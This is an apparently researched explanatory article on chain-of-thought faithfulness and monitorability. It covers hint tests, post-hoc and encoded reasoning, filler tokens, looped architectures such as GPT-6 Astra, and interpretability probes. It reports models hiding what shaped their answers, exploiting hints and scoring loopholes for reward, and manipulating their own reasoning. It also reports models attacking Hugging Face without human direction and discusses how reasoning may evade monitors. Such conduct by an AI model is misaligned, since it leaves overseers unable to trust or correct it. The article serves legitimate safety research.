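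Participants rated the raw text and the summary as the least helpful formats for understanding how the model reached its answer. But these formats seemed to help most when participants were already familiar with a problem. This fits the example of the borrower with the permanent job, who can check the reasoning against something they know.

How reasoning is organised also matters. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 participants solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. These included a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, so that a wrong final answer could not make one format look worse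 than another. They inserted a single error into each of 42 solutions and asked participants to find it and identify its type.

Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct solutions and reported high trust and little willingness to check. Lim and colleagues did not test the summaries that providers show, but those are also tidied up for the reader. OpenAI's sample summary about the capital of France, for instance, has a bold heading. If a company chose the format its users said they liked best, errors could become harder to find.

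In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read flawed chains of reasoning, reported whether they noticed an error, and rated how much they agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it. Those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether people liked the conclusion, and many gave high ratings to reasoning whose flaws they had missed.

These are correlations, so agreement may lead people to overlook errors, or the reverse. Participants were also poor at noticing missing steps, possibly because readers fill the gaps themselves, as listeners do when a speaker leaves out an obvious premise. This is a particular problem for summaries, which leave things out by design. A borrower reading the summary of the loan comparison would have to notice that a question about early repayment fees was missing, without knowing that the model had ever raised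 it.

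## Whether the written reasoning reports what shaped the answer

Even if the bank let the borrower read the whole raw chain of thought, the borrower would still need to know whether the text reports what led to the recommendation. In the invented example, the model stated the bank's instruction in its first sentence. But it could have written only about payments and interest, even though the instruction decided the answer.

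Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reports what shaped the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the standard definition that faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split the idea into four conditions. Each written step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on those steps, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must meet standards such as logical correctness. They ask for a correct, simplified account of the causes that mattered, not a record of every calculation inside the network. The condition about logic fits awkwardly with the rest because, as they accept, a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

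### Faithful, legible and correct

How easy a model's reasoning is to follow doesn't show whether it is faithful. DeepSeek R1's early mixture of English and Chinese was hard to read but may have been a good record of how the model reached its answers.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If the model miscalculates the interest on loan A as $1,821 and recommends loan B for that reason, its reasoning is wrong but faithful. If the bank's instruction determines the answer but the text lists only correct figures, the reasoning is correct but unfaithful.

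A correct answer is also weak evidence that the written reasoning is valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems, using only valid reasoning. A program can check every written step in such problems. On the hardest test problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In more than half of these cases, the arithmetic was correct but a step used the wrong quantities, an error a reader would notice only by checking the step against the problem.

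Barez and colleagues describe a similar slip in larger models. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and then, a few lines later, use the correct value, 13, in a sum without mentioning the change. Some computation missing from the text must have corrected the error.

### Three ways the text can fail

Lanham and colleagues distinguished three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful and tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters for each.

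A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting the chain of thought short after each sentence and asking for an immediate answer. If the answer is the same however little text the model has, the text probably did not produce it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The researchers also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, with similar results. A justification written afterwards can still be true, just as a doctor who recognises measles at a glance can then correctly describe the rash that led to the diagnosis.

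The text may also help only by giving the model more computation. Each extra token brings another forward pass, which the network could use for work unrelated to the words. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so extra passes alone did not help the model they tested. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models trained with such filler solved problems they had previously failed. Text can evidently help a model without being a valid argument for the answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained one of their small models on lightly scrambled working, and it got 60% of the hardest problems right, compared with 58% for the model trained on clean working, although none of the working it wrote passed the program's checks.

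The remaining possibility is that the written reasoning contains a code. A model might, for instance, begin with "First" when it leans towards loan A and "To start" when it leans towards loan B, and later tokens could depend on that choice of words, while a reader would see an ordinary comparison of loans. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning, which would destroy most codes of this kind, and accuracy stayed about the same. Roger and Greenblatt later showed that language models can encode information this way.

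These results come from a model whose reasoning averaged four sentences. Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens and are trained differently, so the three failures are more useful as things to test for than as findings about current models.

### How the hint test works

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer and compare it with the model's written reasoning, so Turpin and colleagues planted a cause themselves in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when the models picked a wrong option, they argued for it in detail.

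Later researchers turned this into a standard test. The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, records its answer, say C, and then asks again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. Most answers stay the same. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switches to B, because there the hint seems to have caused the answer. A person or another model then checks whether the chain of thought in each of these cases mentions the hint. If 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 25 of their chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 25%.

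Some of the 100 switches may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A model that would have changed its answer anyway has no influence to report. The tester can estimate the number of such cases from switches to options that nobody hinted at. With four options, two remain besides the original answer and the hinted one. If 20 answers moved to those two, chance accounts for about 10 per option, and so for about 10 of the 100 switches to the hinted option. The corrected score is then 25 out of 90, or 28%:

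*corrected score = mentions / (switches to the hint − switches to other options / (number of options − 2))*

This assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options and that the model never mentions the hint when it switches by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, instead used open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

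### What hint tests have found

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports the best-known version of this test, which used six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In a further experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning came to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

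*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same six categories to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, and the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. One category, a reordering of the options, changed too few answers to analyse. Young scored the others in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search picked out texts that referred to the hint, and three other models judged the rest.

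| What the hint told the model | Score, Claude as judge | Score, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data with the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

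Whether a model's reasoning is rated faithful depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a hint. For example, a model can note that a professor favours B and then appear to derive B from the physics alone. A keyword search counts that text as faithful, even though it hides the professor's influence about as well as leaving the professor out would. Claude judged models to be least open about hints that put social pressure on them and most open about hints that involved breaking rules.

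Scores also varied between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a later DeepSeek model, and model size explained little of the difference. Training as a reasoning model seems to help. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

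R1 has scored 39%, 59% and, in Young's test, 75%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, his judge had broader criteria, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two tests. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used. All three results show that R1 often leaves out something that changed its answer.

Young also searched for the keywords in the final answers, the only text many users see. References to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Someone who reads only the answer will usually miss an influence that the chain of thought mentions.

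### The study of 11 models

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When simply asked to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This figure is not comparable with Chen's 25%, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, where there is little reason to expect it to mention the hint.

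Hints that appealed to the user's opinion, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B", were the most effective of seven types. Models followed them in 45.5% of trials, compared with 40.9% for hints that appealed to a textbook and less than 16% for each of the other types. It is worrying that models mentioned such effective hints in less than half of trials (43.6%). They mentioned three technical types even less often, at 36% to 40%, which contradicts the claim in Mehta's summary that models reported user-opinion hints least. The comparison rests on about 110 trials per type with only some of the models.

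Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and in 99.4% of ordinary trials they said yes. Mehta concluded that they had deliberately left it out. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it by rereading the question, and the follow-up question was leading. In a related experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported one 68.2% of the time. The published counts also seem inconsistent. They list 317 cases in which a model followed a hint and then denied it in the follow-up, but the confirmation rates imply only about 33 denials, unless some models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

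Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. Instructing them to report hints raised the reporting rate to between 85% and 100%, but in a separate comparison accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and the models followed misleading hints more often. A bank therefore could not fix the problem by adding either message to the system prompt.

### When the answer settles

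The hint test gives one result per answer. Several 2026 studies instead followed the reasoning step by step to find when the model settles on its answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b at many points in their reasoning and predicted the final answer in three ways: using a small program that read the activations, making the model answer immediately, and having a second model read only the text so far. On general knowledge questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, but the second model could not predict the answer from the text until much later. On graduate-level science questions, R1's text revealed the answer about as early as its activations did, while gpt-oss's text still lagged somewhat. The models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where their internal confidence also shifted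 considerably, so a "wait" in the text often reflects a change inside the model.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often move from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the written reasoning ends. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of problems. At each step they checked whether the model's activations already favoured the right answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the answer had already settled but the model was still writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed accuracy.

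The 61.9% figure is about timing. A model that reaches the answer at step two and writes it at step six, after setting out its working, scores poorly even if the working is accurate. The result still matters to anyone reading the reasoning behind the loan recommendation, because several paragraphs weighing loan A against loan B may suggest that the model could have chosen either one when its answer was already fixed.

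### Tasks that need written reasoning

The main reply to this evidence, from Emmons and colleagues in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), is that a model must write out the intermediate steps when a task is too hard to do without them, so its answer depends on those steps. If the model can answer without writing anything, the text need not reflect how it reached the answer. As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, some harmful behaviour needs enough planning that the model has to write out the steps, so a monitor can benefit from reading the text even if it leaves other things out.

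Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning when the problem is harder. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the error should carry through to it. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. In 94.5% of the school mathematics cases, the model reached the right answer without remarking on the error. To rule out the kind of error as the reason for these differences, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, and the error carried through 64.5% of the time.

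This supports Emmons and colleagues, at least for the small models that Jia and Mu used. But "hard" here means hard for the particular model, so a more capable successor may not need written reasoning for a task that requires it today. Li and colleagues' results fit less well, because text and internal state tended to agree least in the settings where written reasoning improved accuracy most. An answer can also depend on both every written step and something unwritten. The chatbot may need to write out the interest calculations to compare the loans, but it can obey an instruction to favour loan B without writing anything about it.

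### Explanations that predict behaviour

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

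*score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 6/20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, and the researchers drew the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

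Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer, and the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But an outsider could have supplied most of the information that improved the scores by thinking of a sensible reason for the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson believed people do when they explain themselves.

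Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that principle.

An explanation can also predict well and still be false. If the bank's chatbot says it recommends the five-year loan for its low monthly payment, that reason will correctly predict most of its recommendations even if it is false, because longer loans usually have lower payments. It would fail only in the rare case where the five-year loan had the higher monthly payment. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and may not be enough where a single failure would be serious.

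### Do hint tests measure the cases that matter?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argued that written reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short account of a network's computation has to omit something. In one experiment, a model saw a hint and wrote reasoning that did not mention it. They then attached that reasoning to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more probable, so the reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence.

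Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention the professor's opinion was close to 90%. For two others it stayed below 50%. For hints in hidden data or visual markings, generating more answers made little difference in any of the three models. The model that judged these texts was unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated some of their other tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and those results held.

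Calling the omission "incompleteness" does not help a borrower who reads one text, not 16, if that text leaves out the fact that explains the recommendation. The text can also influence the answer and still misreport its cause. A model given the bank's instruction may write a persuasive case for loan B, and that case may make the model more likely to recommend loan B while misreporting why the model began to argue for it.

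A more serious limitation is that hint tests use an artificial kind of influence. Following a hint takes no planning, so the tests concentrate on the influences a model least needs to write about. The tests probably reveal little about the complicated schemes Emmons and colleagues had in mind. The hints are also usually wrong. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, perhaps because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working and gives it something to write about. Mayne and colleagues warn that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves testers with fewer changed answers to examine.

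For a commercial instruction, though, the artificial test is quite realistic. "Favour the five-year loan" is short, easy to follow and needs no written steps, like a note that a professor prefers B. The same is true of a user's stated opinion or an applicant's name. But developers train models to obey system prompts and often to keep them confidential, which could make models more likely to leave the instruction out of their written reasoning. Tests with exam hints do not reproduce this effect.

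### Explanation and monitoring

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and is mostly about what a reader may conclude from written reasoning without further checks. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

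Incomplete written reasoning can still help a monitor detect misconduct, because the monitor needs only some sign of it. But someone who wants to know why they received a particular answer needs the reasoning to include the main causes. Barez and colleagues consider a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to check the diagnosis against the patient, but it hides the copying, which might fail in the same way for many other patients. They reply to Emmons and colleagues that a model may rely on its written reasoning for one task and not for another, so researchers have to establish faithfulness task by task.

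Many researchers assume, without testing it, that a chain of thought describes the model's actual computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on this assumption. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes this claim test it and publish the result.

A basic test of the loan chatbot would be to submit the same question with and without the bank's instruction, then check whether the recommendation changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the instruction. The bank could do this in minutes, but the borrower cannot do it without knowing about the instruction and being able to remove it.

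## Reasoning that is never written down, and tools that read it from inside the model

The loan chatbot can obey the bank's instruction without writing anything about it, but if it is a standard transformer, it would probably have to write down some of its work to compare twenty loans with different fees and repayment rules. How much it can work out without writing depends on how many steps it can take in a row before it produces the next token.

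### Why long reasoning needs text

A hypothetical model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 successive steps in one forward pass, counting each layer's work as one step, because each layer works on the output of the one below. Within a step, the model can do many calculations in parallel, such as the interest on loan A and on loan B. But if a problem needs 150 results, each depending on the one before, and the model has no shortcut, it cannot solve the problem in a single pass.

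Writing gets around this limit, because another 100 steps can build on each written token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to 100,000 successive steps. But with a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, the choice of each token carries at most 17 bits of information from one set of steps to the next. The internal state the model computes for each token might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, which is some 7,700 times as much.

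Attention can pass much more than 17 bits from one token to the next, but it does not lengthen the chain of steps, because this information still moves only upwards through the layers.

Now suppose the designer uses recurrent depth, making the model a looped transformer that sends each token through the same 100 layers four times. Each token then allows 400 successive steps, and the model passes its full internal state of 131,000 bits from one loop to the next without writing any of it as text. In practice, designers often loop only a block of layers.

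| Design | Steps per token | Steps over 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, used once | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 of the 100 layers used four times | 220 | 220,000 | 455 |
| All 100 layers used four times | 400 | 400,000 | 250 |

The fully looped model could do the same long calculation with a quarter of the text. A model with 400 ordinary layers could too, so the number of steps between tokens matters to a reader, whether those steps come from loops or extra layers.

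*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this limit as one of two reasons why developers can monitor written reasoning. The other is that models have struggled to keep information out of the text even when told to.

### Meaningless tokens that improve answers

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots did not improve their model's accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in experiments with 13 models that some newer models do benefit from meaningless text. They showed each model ten worked examples, asked a question and made the model answer immediately. In a second run, they put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. These filler tokens were the same for every question, so they carried no information about any particular question.

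With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5 got 81.8% of four-digit multiplications right, up from 71.8%. On arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost 11 points on the nested problems, several open-weight models gained only on multiplication, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. The largest rise, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on the nested problems, is less reliable. Customers cannot insert text at the start of that model's answers, so it had to write the filler itself, and the two scores may cover different selections of responses.

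Filler adds no sequential steps to the sum above, because a fixed token carries no result back to the bottom layer. It may let the model do more calculations in parallel. But in one test on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question. In that case, those positions cannot have been used to work on the problem, and the filler may have only changed how the model distributed its attention.

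They also tested whether a model could use filler to follow a hidden rule. The system prompt told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of the two numbers was odd. With filler, the model obeyed in 44.5% of these cases, up from 33.5%, and its other multiplications were as accurate as before. Nothing in the text showed the model checking the rule. But the rule is very easy, since a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules.

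Attempts to train Qwen to do this unwritten computation mostly failed. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences among kinds of filler (names of colours and fruits, for example) but no lasting advantage from using it. When Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen for working on one problem inside its written reasoning about another, it found loopholes in the scoring instead. The experiments show that unwritten computation can affect answers in ordinary commercial models, but the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning.

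### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

A larger change came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve in a single forward pass. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the number of minutes a human needs for problems that the model solves about half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

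The institute warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra's training data could have included some of the problems or close copies of them (contamination). The institute also had little time for testing. Even if the estimate is right, it does not mean that Astra reasons silently for half an hour, since people may spend most of those 30 minutes on steps that a model can do in parallel or skip by recognising the type of problem.

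*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis from the same month, covered 37 sets of tasks and put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. This range depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would score zero on much longer tasks, which is reasonable but untested. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it would start to fail, and the curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave an estimate of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, each with a score of zero, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

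The raw scores are easier to interpret. For comparison, GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had a horizon of about 3 minutes.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
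| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The two models had different instructions, and Astra answered each question only once, but that can't explain differences of 40 or 60 points. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error but failed most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles. Solving these puzzles usually takes a long series of deductions, so the failures fit the serial-depth argument. Filler also helped Astra on competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its score by about 12 points, but filler lowered its score on one test of strategic reasoning.

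### Designs that reason in internal states

Some researchers have deliberately built models that replace written reasoning with internal computation. In a 2024 design by Hao and colleagues, the model takes its final internal state as its next input without first converting it to a token. With the invented figures, each step in the chain would carry 131,000 bits instead of 17, and the chain could continue indefinitely without producing anything a person could read. AI researchers often call such internal messages "neuralese". Deng and colleagues instead removed written steps from the training examples a few at a time. Their model eventually solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems with no visible reasoning.

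Looped transformers are a milder case, because the model must still produce a token after a limited number of loops. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, used 32 loops on average in training and could run with 64. Larger looped models have used fewer, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, from July 2026. These figures come from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online essay that took them from a literature summary written by an AI model. If these figures are right, a few loops may currently be the most efficient choice, though the essay reports finding no direct test of this in models as large as the leading ones.

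Developers have commercial reasons to try looping. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Reasoning that never appears as text is also harder for rivals to copy by distillation.

Researchers disagree about how long a chain of unwritten reasoning is too long. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 successive operations without passing through readable words. By his count, GPT-3 performed about 400 operations in a forward pass, so it could have looped 250 times before reaching that limit. Geoffrey Irving considers such limits far too generous. He says specialists in the theory of computation have told him that limiting the depth of a calculation achieves little unless the limit is very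 low.

### The dispute over Astra

Days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction in July 2026, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

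OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, like the invented model, Astra would allow at most 200 steps per token. Pachocki agreed that monitoring was becoming harder but attributed this to causes other than the architecture. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI also disputed The Information's report and said that Astra's tendency to write less reasoning was not intentional.

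OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave three causes in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pre-training has also made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

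Pachocki's statement about depth addresses the worst fears. Astra writes out its reasoning on hard tasks, and a model with 32 layers looped twice should be no harder to monitor than one with 64 ordinary layers. But the statement does not establish that the architecture had little effect. Earlier experiments suggested that a model's time horizon without written reasoning doubles with about 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, and the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would need only about 2.3 times the depth. The 1.3 figure is uncertain, and loops may well add less than new layers. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, so his statement does not show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better pre-training could account for the whole rise, but outsiders cannot tell from what OpenAI has said whether it does.

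Other critics worried more about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the number of loops was a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. Ordinary models are harder to scale this way, because adding layers makes training slower and more expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that competitors might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues called for preserving readable reasoning, so both sides share that aim, but they disagree about whether anyone outside OpenAI should have to rely on its restraint. Outsiders would need details of the architecture to answer Greenblatt's question.

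### Probes and the logit lens

If models do more of their reasoning in activations, people who want to follow it will have to read the activations. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might need to monitor activations as well as written reasoning, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Research on tools for doing this is part of a field called interpretability.

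The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that looks for one property in the activations. To find out whether the loan chatbot is leaning towards loan B, an engineer would collect many conversations with a known outcome and record the activations *a₁* to *aₙ* in each. Software would then find weights *w₁* to *wₙ* and a constant *b* so that

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b*

is high when the model goes on to recommend loan B and low when it does not. The engineer can then apply the formula to a new conversation before the model has answered. Boppana and colleagues used probes in this way to predict a model's answer long before it appeared in the text.

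Probes can also detect some kinds of dishonesty. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested one on an open-weight Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still judged it not good enough to be a robust defence. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it may react to something that merely accompanies deception, such as a discussion of crime.

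Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Baherwani and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of filler in Qwen. Animal names helped the model count variables in computer code, while Fibonacci numbers helped much less. Copying activations from the animal run into the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers in the Fibonacci run recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying them into layers near the top lowered accuracy. This locates the useful signal in the early layers but does not show what the model calculated with it.

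The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It decodes the activations in a middle layer as if they were the network's final output, showing which token they would produce. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried it on a model they had trained to write its reasoning in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "loan" becomes "ybna". In the middle and later layers, the lens often showed the English word the model was about to write in cipher. A second model turned these fragments into readable paragraphs, and a third rated them as matching much of the original reasoning.

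Fang and Marks made the task fairly easy. They trained the model on English reasoning converted into cipher, so its internal states probably stayed close to English. A model that developed its own shorthand through reinforcement learning might have no English words in its middle layers for the lens to find. Their questions were also simple, such as asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born.

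### Features, circuits and a sum

Probes require a guess about what to look for. Researchers have tried to avoid this by having software sort the activations into recognisable parts. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and represents each internal state as a combination of a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they amplified this feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

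Features that people recognise have proved easier to find than to use. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025) that features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority.

Circuit tracing goes further by mapping how features influence one another to produce an answer. Researchers first replace part of the network with a substitute built from features. They trace which features activate which others for a given question, then suppress some of them in the real model to check whether the answer changes as the map predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the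 total, while another used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to work out that the last digit was 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method gives the right result, but the tracing showed a different calculation. The model probably learned to explain sums from text written by people, and learned separately to do them by being trained to predict the right number. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, it gave a plausible explanation instead of the real one.

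In the example, the model did the sum without writing out any steps. If it had written out the carrying before giving the total, those steps might well have produced the answer. Tracing can also test written reasoning. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation too hard for it and said they had got 4. The model wrote steps leading to 4, and the tracing showed that it had chosen an intermediate figure by working backwards from the suggested answer. A similar trace of the loan chatbot could show whether the bank's instruction came before the reasons for loan B.

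Tracing is slow and often fails. Anthropic's researchers reported that it gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours to analyse, and the resulting map covered only part of the computation and did not explain what determined where the model directed its attention. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a loan, too many for anyone to check them all this way.

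### Models that describe activations

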